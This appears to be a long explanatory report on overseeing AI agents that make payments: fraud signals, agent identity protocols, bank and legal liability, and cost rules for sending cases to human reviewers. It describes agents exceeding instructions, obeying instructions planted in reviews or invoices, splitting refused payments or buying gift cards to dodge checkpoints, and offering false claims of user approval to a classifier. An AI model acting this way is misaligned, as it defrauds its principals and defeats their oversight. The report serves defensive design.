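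| Agent platform | the instruction, the review and the agent's steps | the order, before the agent sends it | from milliseconds to about a second |
| Wallet | the amount, the payee and the spending limit | the release of the card credentials | milliseconds |
| Merchant | the order and the delivery address | the sale or the shipment | about a second for the sale, hours or days for the shipment |
| Payment network | payments to this shop from many banks' customers | the charge, or the agent's use of the card | about a second |
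| Bank | the firm's account history and the shop's name | a card charge, a transfer or the whole account | about a second for a card, sometimes days for a transfer |

The merchant can stop the sale but has no reason to, because the merchant is the fraudster. The wallet provider sees a payment within the limit. The platform has the text of the review, and the network may know that other cardholders have complained about the shop, but neither has both pieces of information. The bank can tell that the firm has never paid this shop before, but that is also true of many honest purchases.

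Some arithmetic shows how much the parties lose by keeping this evidence apart. If the signals are independent of one another,

odds that the payment is bad = starting odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃,

where each *L* is the number of times more common a signal is among bad payments than among legitimate ones. Suppose there is one bad payment for every 1,000 legitimate ones, and *L* is 30 for the suspicious review, 20 for the complaints and 3 for the new payee (all invented figures). Separately, the signals raise the probability of a bad payment to about 3%, 2% and 0.3%, and few operators would block a payment on any of those. Together they raise it to 64%. The true figure would probably be lower, since a shop with many complaints is often new to its customers and the last two signals therefore overlap.

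An ordinary x402 payment involves no bank or card network, so the wallet is often the last place where the firm can stop it.

Reid and colleagues link this loss of control to who governs the agents. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can stop all of them. If several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, each can stop only its own, and on the open internet there may be no shared rules. The printer purchase falls between the last two cases, because the card network's rules cover the payment but not what the agent reads beforehand.

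### The data that disappear when an agent shops

Merchants lose some of their usual evidence when an agent places the order. Riskified's *Agentic commerce means detecting fraud with less data* sorts that evidence into three groups. Interaction data describe the shopper's device, connection, location and behaviour on the site. Customer data include the name, email and delivery address, and order data cover the products, quantities and means of payment. Merchants still receive customer and order data when an agent shops, but much of the interaction data is missing or generic because no person is browsing the site.

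Riskified, which sells fraud detection to online shops, tested Instant Checkout, a feature that let people buy products inside OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to the payments news site The Paypers, Riskified found that these purchases lacked 34% of the data that fraud models like its own normally use. Riskified's researchers also found that orders went through that they thought a competent fraud system should have declined.

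This finding comes from a vendor that offers a solution to the problem. The 34% is the share of data that is missing, not the loss of accuracy, which could be large or small. Some of the missing data, such as typing patterns, would have been misleading for an agent anyway. The checkout has also changed. Trusted Agents' *The Agentic Shift*, a newsletter from March 2026, reports that OpenAI was stepping back from handling transactions directly and was instead routing purchases through other companies' apps. The problem remains wherever a merchant deals with software instead of a browser that a customer is using.

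Riskified suggests filling the gap with information from other merchants. If the customer behind the printer order has bought from several shops in person, a shared network can link the agent's order to that history through the email or delivery address. This helps establish that the customer is real, but only the platform's records can show whether the customer wanted a printer from this shop.

### Proving who the agent is and what it may do

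Payment companies are building ways to send some of this evidence with the payment. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant or payment company recognise and authenticate an agent, so that it doesn't have to treat every bot as an attack. Google's AP2 adds the signed mandates described earlier. According to American Banker's *What banks need to know about Google's AI agent protocol*, more than 60 payment and technology companies helped launch AP2, which covers cards, stablecoins and real-time bank transfers. Google and Mastercard have since announced Verifiable Intent, another cryptographic framework for the same purpose.

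Mastercard says its Agent Pay scheme makes the agent a visible participant in the payment. In the scheme's first Australian transactions, an agent bought cinema tickets with a Commonwealth Bank debit card. If a bank can see that an agent made a purchase, it can compare that purchase with other agents' purchases instead of the customer's shopping habits. This addresses part of the problem with profiles built on people's behaviour.

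A signed mandate is most useful as evidence in a dispute. If the firm signed "one printer, up to $300", it can't later claim that it never asked for a printer, and an honest shop can use the mandate to prove that it did. The signature proves that nobody altered the mandate, but the mandate may still leave out some of the firm's instructions. If the words "from an established retailer" appeared only in the chat, and the agent ignored them by buying from a fraudulent shop, the signed record would support the shop.

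The mandate also does not show that the seller is genuine. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, reports that Ask Silver, a scam-detection service, found fraudulent websites posing as established British retailers in ChatGPT's shopping recommendations. The magazine argues that most major protocols help sellers trust buyers, and that helping buyers trust sellers has received far less attention. In the printer example, the firm could lose $280 to a fake seller even if its agent passed every check.

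Two pilots use "know your agent" checks, named after the "know your customer" checks banks run on people. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reports that Visa is running a live pilot with BILL and Billtrust, whose software handles invoices for buyers and suppliers. When an agent starts to pay an approved invoice, Billtrust authenticates the agent through Visa's protocol, and BILL then completes the payment.

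The other pilot is between Hyundai Card, a Korean card company, and Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit. Hyundai Card's agent managed a euro account in Frankfurt and could request currency trades to keep enough money in it. Kinexys's agent checked the identity and authority of Hyundai Card's agent, compared each request with a digitally signed mandate, then executed the trade, passed it to a person or refused it. This process is close to the control loop described in the first section.

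Neither pilot tests the hardest part of the problem. The invoices are already approved when the agent pays them, and Kinexys holds the account, the mandate and the request, so it sees far more than a bank does when an agent shops online. The Kinexys test also involved only one agent on each side. Daly gives no error rates for either pilot and concludes that both are far from letting agents choose suppliers and negotiate terms on their own.

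Common standards are at an even earlier stage. Electronic Payments International reports that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa have proposed shared principles for registering and identifying agents across their networks, but that each would continue to do its own verification and make its own decisions. One network could therefore still refuse an agent with a good record on another. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, considers whether a central body should make agent identity compulsory. It also notes that fraud controls and legal certainty depend on payment systems giving the same result for the same input. An agent may respond differently to the same request, so knowing its identity is less useful for predicting what it will do next.

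### The warning from six banks

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published a joint paper, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. The banks warn that agents could increase fraud, scams and disputes, and that the technology is moving faster than consumer protection. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) quotes their complaints about "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" and about dispute procedures that leave out some of the parties involved.

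In their paper, the banks object to agents asking customers for their card details and entering them directly into websites, according to Reuters' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* (2026). A payment made this way needn't carry any marker of the agent's identity, so the bank may see only an ordinary online purchase. The banks also fear that agents will steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. The reason, according to the Greek trade publication InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026), is that the agent's provider might earn a higher commission or spend less on computing if the agent chooses one product or payment method over another.

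The paper's main remedy is an audit record that covers a payment from the customer's instructions to the outcome. It would also document the customer's identity and intent, and investigators could use it to trace fraud and recover money. Responsibility for a loss would depend on where the risk or error entered. The paper also wants each company to have access only to the data it needs, with the customer's consent for anything more. These aims conflict because a fraud team will often want the customer's whole conversation with the agent, which may include a lot unrelated to the purchase. A signed statement of the relevant limits would reveal less but omit some of the evidence.

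The principles are voluntary and have no timetable, though the banks plan a further paper on how to apply them. The banks also have a financial interest in the outcome, because they would pay less if agent providers shared the losses and would lose business if agents moved customers away from cards. Their complaint about disputes still has merit, because the party with the best record of the instruction currently has no formal place in a dispute between a shop and a bank.

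### What the law covers

Four sets of rules show how differently governments treat these payments:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it name AI agents? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK power to delay payments | in force since 30 October 2024 | no | lets a bank hold a suspicious transfer |
| EU payment law | in force, with an agreed replacement that doesn't apply yet | no | requires fraud monitoring and allows blocks |
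| EU AI Act | in force, but most duties for high-risk systems come later | no | requires human oversight of high-risk systems |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | published in January 2026, voluntary | yes | recommends limits, monitoring and human approval |

In British and EU payment law, an "agent" is a business that provides payment services on behalf of a payment company.

### Britain: up to 72 more hours

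A British bank normally has to get a transfer to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. According to HM Treasury's memorandum on the amended rules, a bank may now delay certain payments by up to a further 72 hours. The power broadly covers sterling transfers that the payer sends within the UK, so it excludes card payments. To use it, the bank must have reasonable grounds, by the original deadline, to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), the bank must also need the time to make enquiries with the customer or another relevant party, and the delay can last no longer than necessary.

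If an agent orders a £9,000 transfer on Monday after reading an invoice with altered bank details, the bank would normally have to complete the transfer by the end of Tuesday. If it has good reason by then to suspect that a fraudster altered the invoice, it can hold the money until the end of Friday while it contacts the firm. But many British transfers arrive within seconds, so the bank can use this extra time only if it spots the problem before it sends the money.

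The bank can use this power only if it suspects that a third party acted dishonestly. A planted instruction clearly qualifies, and an overcharging seller may too, because under HM Treasury's *Draft SI The Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024* the third party can be the recipient. The bank can't use the power because of an agent's error alone, such as misreading an order and paying ten times too much or paying twice after a lost connection, however abnormal the payment looks.

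If the bank wrongly delays a payment, the draft makes it liable for the charges and interest that the delay causes the customer, whether or not the payment eventually goes through. This would cover a late fee on the £9,000 invoice, but it might not cover the customer's loss if the supplier sold the last item to somebody else.

If a bank wrongly releases a payment that the customer did not authorise, it must generally refund the money. For authorised transfers, Britain has had a compulsory scheme since October 2024 that lets consumers, very small businesses and charities recover up to £85,000 after a scam. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The scheme is for customers whom a fraudster has deceived, and it is unclear whether it applies when only the customer's agent was deceived.

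Payment Expert (2026) notes that British law requires the customer's explicit consent to a payment, a rule designed for people making deliberate decisions. It also notes that the FCA named agentic payments as a live policy question in March 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the Treasury opened a consultation in July on whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments still work when AI agents start or manage payments. The consultation closed on 6 October, and the existing rules stay in place until the government changes them.

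The consultation also covers stablecoins, but the government intends to bring only certain tokens issued in the UK under payment law. An agent using x402 is likely to pay with a dollar token from a foreign issuer, which would not automatically gain these protections.

### The EU: a duty to monitor

EU law requires more than Britain's delay power does, because it makes monitoring compulsory. The technical standards under the Second Payment Services Directive require banks and other payment providers to have systems that detect unauthorised or fraudulent payments. These systems must take account of the amount, known types of fraud, stolen credentials, signs of malware and, where the provider supplied the device or software, abnormal use of it. They compare a payment with what is typical for that customer, which works better for people who make their own payments than for people who have just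 started using an agent.

The general duty doesn't require the analysis to finish before the money moves. The standards do require real-time risk analysis for a provider to use a fraud-based exemption from strong customer authentication. Under that rule, customers must prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone, and for an online payment the proof must relate to a specific amount and payee. This is hard to do when an agent chooses the shop and the price while its principal is unavailable. Britain inherited similar rules, but A&O Shearman, another law firm, says the government has committed to revoking them so that the FCA can set requirements based on outcomes.

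A provider may block a card or similar payment instrument for objectively justified security reasons, including suspected fraud, if its contract with the customer allows this. It must tell the customer and lift the block once the reason no longer applies. It generally can't refuse an authorised payment that meets all the conditions of the contract. Whether a refusal was wrongful and what the customer can recover therefore depend largely on the contract. A bank that wants to hold unusual payments by agents would be wise to say so in its terms.

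If a bank releases a payment that the customer didn't authorise, the directive normally requires the bank to refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer can lose up to €50 in some cases, or the whole amount if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A record that somebody used the card doesn't necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. The directive dates from 2015 and doesn't specify how to treat a customer who willingly gave the card to an AI agent.

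EU negotiators agreed on a replacement, a third directive and a regulation, in November 2025. It will strengthen fraud prevention and make payment providers that lack adequate safeguards cover their customers' losses. That would give banks a stronger reason to stop doubtful agent payments, though they might also stop more legitimate ones. The new legislation appears to contain no separate liability rule for AI agents.

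### The AI Act and Singapore's framework

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on human control of high-risk AI systems, but they probably don't apply to most purchasing agents. Providers must design high-risk systems so that a person can override the output or stop the system. An organisation that uses one must assign competent people to oversee it, and must suspend use if there is reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. An overcharge such as $5.20 for a $4 report is very unlikely to meet that condition.

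The Act treats AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts AI that detects financial fraud. The high-risk duties would therefore usually not apply to an agent that buys printers or to the software that monitors its payments. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The Act provides for fines but has no rule on who must compensate a customer for a bad payment or a mistaken suspension.

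Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, is the only one of the four written for agents. It recommends that organisations set limits on an agent's actions before deploying it, give it a traceable identity, monitor it afterwards, and require a person's approval at important points. Payments are among its examples of irreversible actions that may need such approval. For the firm's agent, this might mean a fixed list of sellers and a person's approval for any new one.

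Under the voluntary framework, organisations remain accountable for what their agents do. The framework has no refund rule, so existing law and the parties' contracts decide who pays if a firm's monitoring system releases a fraudulent payment or blocks an urgent order.

### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Liability is hardest to decide when nobody stole anything, as in the earlier example of the agent that bought a shirt it was only meant to find. The payment looks unauthorised because the shopper never agreed to the purchase, but the shopper did give the agent the means to pay. Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons says the core issue in British law is deciding when a payment exceeds the authority the payer gave, whether because the agent invented something or because it pursued its goal too eagerly.

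American banks have a reason to prefer the second view. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents them, warns that the federal limit on consumers' liability may not apply if a consumer gives a card or credentials to "another person" who then makes unintended payments. It is uncertain whether an AI agent counts as another person. If it does, the consumer could have to pay for the agent's mistakes. Under the same law, such payments no longer count as authorised once the consumer tells the bank that the other person may no longer make them. A consumer who suspends an agent should therefore tell the bank as well as the platform.

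Shoppers' grounds for disputing a payment also depend on whether they used a credit or debit card, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference that November. In the United States, for example, credit card rules cover goods that didn't arrive as agreed, while debit card rules deal mainly with unauthorised or incorrect transfers.

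At the same conference, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. A good argument for this is that the provider has the instruction, controls the agent and can improve it, so making it pay would encourage it to prevent the mistake. The shopper can do little except stop using the agent. But a provider that always had to pay would attract false claims from shoppers who had changed their minds, and it might respond by asking shoppers to confirm every purchase.

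The six banks' rule, that the party through which the risk entered should bear the loss, seems fairer but can be hard to apply. In the printer example, the platform may be responsible because the agent obeyed a planted instruction, and the seller's side may be responsible because a payment company accepted a fraudulent shop as a customer. If the firm left "from an established retailer" out of the signed mandate, it also made the fraud harder to detect. Dividing the $280 between them would require the platform's log, the mandate and the network's record of complaints, and no party currently has all three.

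Customers may complain to their bank about an agent's payment even when the bank doesn't owe them the money. In Banker & Tradesman, the banking lawyer Daniel Hartman says community banks worry about this because customers tend to trust them the most. These banks may want to block more agent payments than the law requires, and some customers would then have legitimate payments refused.

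## When should a case pass to a person?

A reviewer can find out facts that aren't available to any detector, such as whether a colleague asked for a foreign registry report. But a review takes time and money, and the reviewer may get it wrong. A case should therefore pass to a person only when the system's result is uncertain and enough money is at stake.

### When a review pays for itself

Suppose a monitoring system holds a $500 payment and estimates a probability *p* that it is bad. The system can release the payment, block it or send it to a reviewer. Let *L* be the loss from releasing a bad payment, *B* the cost of blocking a legitimate one (a late fee, say) and *r* the cost of a review. If reviewers are always right, the expected costs are:

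- release: *pL*
- block: (1 − *p*)*B*
- review: *r*

A review is the cheapest option when *r* is below both of the other costs, which means

*r* / *L* < *p* < 1 − *r* / *B*.

If *L* is $500, *B* is $50 and *r* is $5, a review is worth its cost when *p* is between 0.01 and 0.90. When *p* is 0.05, releasing the payment costs $25 on average and blocking it costs $47.50, so a $5 review is cheaper than either. When *p* is 0.005, releasing the payment costs only $2.50 on average, which is less than the review, so the system should release it without one.

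A review is worth most when releasing and blocking the payment would cost the same on average, which happens when *p* = *B* / (*L* + *B*), here about 9%. Either choice then costs $45.45 on average, so no review that costs more than this is worth its price at any level of suspicion. If a report costs $4 and going without it would cost the firm another $4, the maximum is $2, so a $5 review of that payment would lose money however suspicious the payment looked.

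The rule needs a probability, which an outlier score doesn't provide. The operator has to look up what happened to earlier payments with similar scores. If 3 out of 100 turned out to be bad, *p* is about 0.03.

The cost of a review, *r*, also includes any loss from waiting for it. If each hour of delay to the $500 payment costs the firm $1 and nobody reviews it for 16 hours, *r* rises from $5 to $21. A review is then worth its cost only when the probability that the payment is bad is between 4% and 58%.

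### When reviewers make mistakes

Now suppose reviewers stop a share *s* of the bad payments they see and wrongly block a share *f* of the legitimate ones. A review then costs *r* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fB*, and it pays when

(*r* + *fB*) / (*sL* + *fB*) < *p* < ((1 − *f*)*B* − *r*) / ((1 − *s*)*L* + (1 − *f*)*B*).

If reviewers stop 80% of bad payments and block 10% of legitimate ones, the range of fraud probabilities where review is worthwhile shrinks from 1%–90% to about 2.5%–28%. If a payment has a 50% chance of being bad, blocking it outright costs $25 on average, while sending it to these reviewers costs $57.50, mainly because they sometimes release a $500 fraud. Strong suspicion is therefore a reason to block a payment rather than send it for review, unless the reviewer is very good.

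Human reviewers can fail to stop dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a coding agent's actions. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

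If reviewers had a catch rate of 13.6% and blocked no legitimate payments, a $5 review of the $500 payment would be worth the cost only if *p* were between 7.4% and 9.3%. If they had the same catch rate but blocked 3% of legitimate payments, the review would never be worth the cost.

This is probably too pessimistic for payments. The testers were working through routine requests and didn't know which behaviour the study measured, whereas a bookkeeper who opens a flagged case knows that something looked wrong. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because the study compared people with its own automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, an operator who assumes that reviewers are always right may send them cases that would be cheaper to block. Slipping a few known bad cases into the queue would give a rough estimate of *s*.

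### Chow's reject option

The rule goes back to early work on machines that read characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to a wrong reading, a correct reading and a refusal to decide. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) then described the best rule for refusing and how the error rate changes with the share of cases refused. Researchers call this refusal to decide the "reject option"; it does not mean blocking a payment.

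*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two classes. If every mistake costs 1 and declining to decide costs *c*, the machine should decline to decide when the probability of either class is between *c* and 1 − *c*, or between 20% and 80% when *c* is 0.2. The payment rule reduces to this when *L* and *B* are both 1. Its range is lopsided in the example above only because a missed fraud costs ten times as much as a wrongly blocked payment.

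*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which they never are. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that separate thresholds for each class can do better when the probabilities contain errors. Instead of using Chow's formula, a payments operator can test many pairs of thresholds on past cases and keep the pair with the lowest total cost. A variant of this method also caps the share of cases that go to people.

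### Which reviewer should get the case?

Chow's rule treats every referral as equally useful, but a method called learning to defer accounts for differences in what reviewers know. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that if all mistakes are equally serious and consulting the expert carries no penalty, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier.

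Suppose the classifier gives a payment to a foreign registry an 80% chance of being legitimate. The firm's bookkeeper, who can ask colleagues about it, gets such cases right 95% of the time, so the system should pass the case to the bookkeeper. If the same bookkeeper gets only 60% of crypto token trades right, the system should decide those itself, even when the classifier's confidence is also 80%.

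Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier together with the part that decides when to defer to an expert. They argue that a simple classifier has limited capacity and shouldn't waste it on cases the expert already handles well. Alves, of the fraud-detection company Feedzai, and co-authors object that this makes the system fragile, because when the expert is away, a classifier that never properly learned those cases has to decide them. For a small firm with one bookkeeper, this risk seems more important than the classifier's limited capacity.

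Limited staff cause a further problem. If one analyst is the best at everything, a system that considers each case separately will send them every case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, propose a method called DeCCaF that works in three steps:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent.
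2. A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that case correctly. It learns from past decisions and needs only one analyst's decision per case.
3. A solver assigns a whole batch of cases at once, minimising the expected cost of mistakes without exceeding anyone's capacity.

The operator sets the capacities when assigning the cases, so the system can adapt to days off without retraining.

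Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic applications to open bank accounts, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A first model raised alerts, and nine simulated analysts and a classifier shared them about equally. Each analyst was better at some kinds of case than others. The table shows the cost of mistakes per 100 alerts in the two main scenarios, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a wrongly rejected application as 0.057:

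| Who decides | First model flags 5% of legitimate applications | First model flags 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the system rejects every flagged application | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and classifier, assigned at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Analysts and classifier, earlier learning-to-defer method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Analysts and classifier, DeCCaF | 3.40 | 3.19 |

Across six scenarios with different costs and alert rates, DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%, apparently compared with the earlier method. It clearly outperformed that method in five scenarios. In the sixth, where wrongly rejecting an application cost very little, it did no better than random assignment.

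These costs leave out the analysts' pay. If a missed fraud costs $500, using DeCCaF and its analysts instead of the classifier alone saves $590 per 100 alerts in the first scenario and $410 in the second. People decide about 90 of those alerts, so the saving covers their time only if each review costs less than about $6.60 in the first scenario or $4.60 in the second. A real system could do better by leaving more of the easy cases to the classifier, which this test prevented by splitting the cases equally.

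The results also depend on how realistic the simulated analysts are. In addition, an account application can wait for the next batch more easily than a payment can. Alves and colleagues also raise a fairness problem. If the system sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's error rate will rise, and a manager may think their work has got worse. Assigning some cases at random would allow analysts to be compared fairly and provide new data on everyone's skills.

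In later work, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) considers teams whose experts come and go, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method for controlling how the work is distributed.

### Reviewing the agent instead of the payment

The median payment in Srivastava and Paul's production data was $0.007, and they assume that a review costs $1. Even if the system were certain that a payment of that size was bad, reviewing it would cost about 143 times as much as losing it. They conclude that at this scale, escalation can only mean having a person examine the agent once enough evidence has accumulated. They think reviewing individual payments is affordable for agents that spend dollars at a time.

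The same rule works for agents if *L* is the total that a review could save. At 20% suspicion, a $1 review pays for itself only if 0.2 × *L* is more than $1, so *L* must be more than $5. That is about 714 payments of $0.007, which an agent making 1,000 payments a day would reach in about 17 hours.

When settled payments can't be reversed, a review can only prevent the payments that the agent would still make before someone noticed the problem anyway. A spending limit caps the total of those payments. If the agent has only $3 left to spend and there is a 20% chance that something is wrong, the expected loss is $0.60, so a $1 review isn't worthwhile.

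The stake is also smaller if the agent loses only part of each payment. If a seller adds 30% to a price of $0.007, the loss is $0.0021 per payment, and it takes about 2,400 payments to reach $5. But that seller may be overcharging hundreds of agents, so it could make sense to review the seller instead and add up the losses of all its customers.

Srivastava and Paul leave open how much evidence should trigger a review. The odds calculation from the printer example gives a rough answer. Suppose one agent in about 1,000 is compromised, and the detector flags 70% of a compromised agent's payments but only 5% of an honest agent's. Each flagged payment then multiplies the odds by 14:

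| Payments flagged in a row | Probability that the agent is compromised | Stake needed for a $1 review | Payments of $0.007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | $72 | about 10,300 |
| 2 | 16% | $6.10 | about 870 |
| 3 | 73% | $1.36 | about 195 |

The second and third alarms matter much more than the first. An unflagged payment between them would lower the odds again, to about a third. The real increase is usually smaller than the table shows, because alarms often share an innocent cause. If an honest agent starts using a new supplier, its first few payments to that supplier may all look odd.

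At 20% suspicion, a review is cheaper than automatic suspension only if wrongly suspending the agent would cost more than $1.25. Wrongly suspending an agent that collects weather data for a hobby project may cost less than that, so the system can suspend it without a review and let its owner restart it.

### Reasons to escalate besides the score

In the three-tier scheme of Tomašev and colleagues, people see only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases. A risk score alone is a poor way to find these. Four other triggers can help:

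- **Novelty.** If the system has seen nothing like a payment before, its estimate of *p* is little more than a guess. But every new seller is novel at first, so this trigger needs a minimum amount.
- **Irreversibility.** If a card payment of $500 has an 80% chance of a full refund after fraud, the expected loss *L* is only $100, and a $5 review starts to pay at a suspicion of 5%. For a final x402 payment it pays from 1%.
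- **Repeated refusals.** An agent that keeps attempting blocked payments may be under someone else's control, or its mandate may be out of date. A person can often tell which.
- **Conflict between detectors.** If a price check puts the probability of a bad payment at 1% and a language model that has read the principal's instructions puts it at 90%, averaging them hides the useful fact that they disagree.

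Some disagreements don't need a person, since a failed payee check is enough to stop a payment.

An agent can also request a review itself, and Luo and Leon-Garcia's design allows this alongside fixed checkpoints. Such requests are useful when an honest agent receives an ambiguous instruction, such as "order more paper" without a quantity. A hijacked agent has no reason to ask, so the fixed checkpoints have to cover anything expensive.

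It is also safer for the operator to put a fixed checkpoint where the wallet signs, since every payment from that wallet has to pass through there. A checkpoint on one command or payment method can be bypassed. In its guidance for Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic warns that a rule requiring approval for a particular upload command misses the same command written slightly differently. Similarly, a purchasing agent could avoid a checkpoint on bank transfers by buying gift cards.

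### How a coding agent hands back control

Claude Code, which writes software and runs commands on a user's computer, provides one of the best-documented examples of escalation after repeated refusals. It used to ask the user's permission for most actions. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in which the system makes these decisions itself. Fixed rules decide many of them, and a second AI model, the classifier, reviews most of the other actions before they run. Auto mode is now the default for interactive use in a terminal.

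If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach instead of working around the block. The user doesn't need to act. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode pauses after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and the system starts asking the user for approval again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why a single block doesn't stop the session. In a test on 10,000 real actions, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If these errors are independent, a session with 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of at least one false block, so stopping at every block would interrupt most long tasks. Under the same assumption, three false blocks in a row would almost never happen.

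In practice the errors aren't independent. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. A firm that monitors payments should expect the same. If its monitor refuses three of an agent's payments to one supplier, the most likely explanation may be that nobody added the supplier to the approved list. A person still needs to review the case, but the remedy may be to correct the list rather than suspend the agent.

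Three attempts may be too many for irreversible payments. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the classifier missed 17%. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that tried three times would succeed at least once 43% of the time. A payment system could pass the case to a person after the first refusal of a large payment, and allow a few more attempts for small ones.

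After a refusal, a coding agent can often reach the same goal more safely, for instance by deleting one file it created instead of a whole folder, but a purchasing agent may split the refused sum into smaller payments. The system should treat a second attempt at the same purchase as part of the same case, even if the amount or the payee has changed.

Counting refusals also fails to catch an agent whose bad actions all get through. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user said for permission. The agent that bought a shirt when told only to find one could get through in the same way.

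### What the reviewer needs to see

When an action needs approval, Luo and Leon-Garcia's system pauses it and shows the reviewer the proposed action and the relevant context. For the $38 registry report, a useful case file would contain:

- the exact amount, the payee, the payment address and when the offer expires
- the principal's original instruction and the relevant part of the mandate
- what the agent usually pays, and whether it has paid this seller before
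- why the system flagged the payment, including any detectors that disagreed
- where the agent found the seller and its payment address
- earlier attempts at the same purchase, and any payments whose outcome is still unknown
- what happens if the reviewer approves, refuses or doesn't answer.

All of this should fit on one screen, unlike the warnings that Citigroup's trader overrode.

The agent's own explanation should come last and be clearly labeled, because a human reviewer may be as easy to persuade as a classifier. Anthropic withholds the explanation from the classifier because an agent can produce persuasive but false arguments, such as that the user has already approved an action. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

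Without those results, the classifier can't determine whether an agent that cancels job "abc123" looked up that name or made it up, if the user never mentioned it. This gap would be serious for a payment, because an altered payment address often comes from an invoice or web page the agent has read. A human reviewer should see where the address came from without relying on the agent's account of it.

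Reviewers may also judge a whole task better than a series of small steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. The difference doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, because they may reject a plan out of preference, but it is consistent with the argument for reviewing agents instead of payments. A bookkeeper who sees "buy 40 company reports for about $160" can tell whether the job makes sense, which is hard to judge from the seventeenth $4 request.

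### Who may release a payment?

Claude Code's settings include several levels of authority that a payment system could copy. In auto mode, there are some blocks that the user cannot lift with any instruction. The user can lift others only by naming the exact action and what makes it dangerous, so "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. An approval normally covers one action, unless the user says it also applies to later ones.

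For the firm's agent, this might work as follows:

| Decision | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| Release one held payment within the mandate | the bookkeeper |
| Approve a new seller for future payments | the bookkeeper, after checking the payment address independently |
| Raise the $50 limit or extend the mandate | the owner |
| Release a payment to someone on a sanctions list | nobody at the firm |
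| Suspend the agent | anyone who suspects a problem |
| Restore a suspended agent | two people, as AWS recommends |

Suspending a transaction requires less authority than releasing one because a mistaken suspension usually does less harm than a mistaken release and is easier to undo. An approval should name the payee, amount and purpose, as in "pay this registry $38 for this report". If a bookkeeper types only "go ahead", the agent may also apply the permission to the next purchase.

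The agent must not be able to widen its own authority. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, the software that coordinates the agents can propose changes to their permissions, but a separate program with fixed rules checks each proposal against the current limits. Changing those limits requires independent authorisation. Anthropic similarly ignores classifier settings stored in the project folder, since a downloaded project could otherwise include rules that approve its own actions. Likewise, nothing in a seller's invoice should be able to add that seller to the approved list.

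Claude Code lets an organisation set blocks for all its developers, but a developer's personal exception can override some of them. For actions that must never run, Anthropic advises using a different kind of rule that takes effect before the classifier. It also warns that when the software shortens a long session, it may drop a message in which the user set a limit, so the classifier may no longer apply that limit. This is another reason to enforce spending limits in the wallet.

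### If nobody answers in time

The system can't hold a payment indefinitely, because the seller's offer may expire. When time runs out, it must either release or refuse the payment, and it should refuse if *p* is above *B* / (*L* + *B*), which is about 9% in the $500 example. It would therefore refuse that payment at 20% suspicion and release it at 5%.

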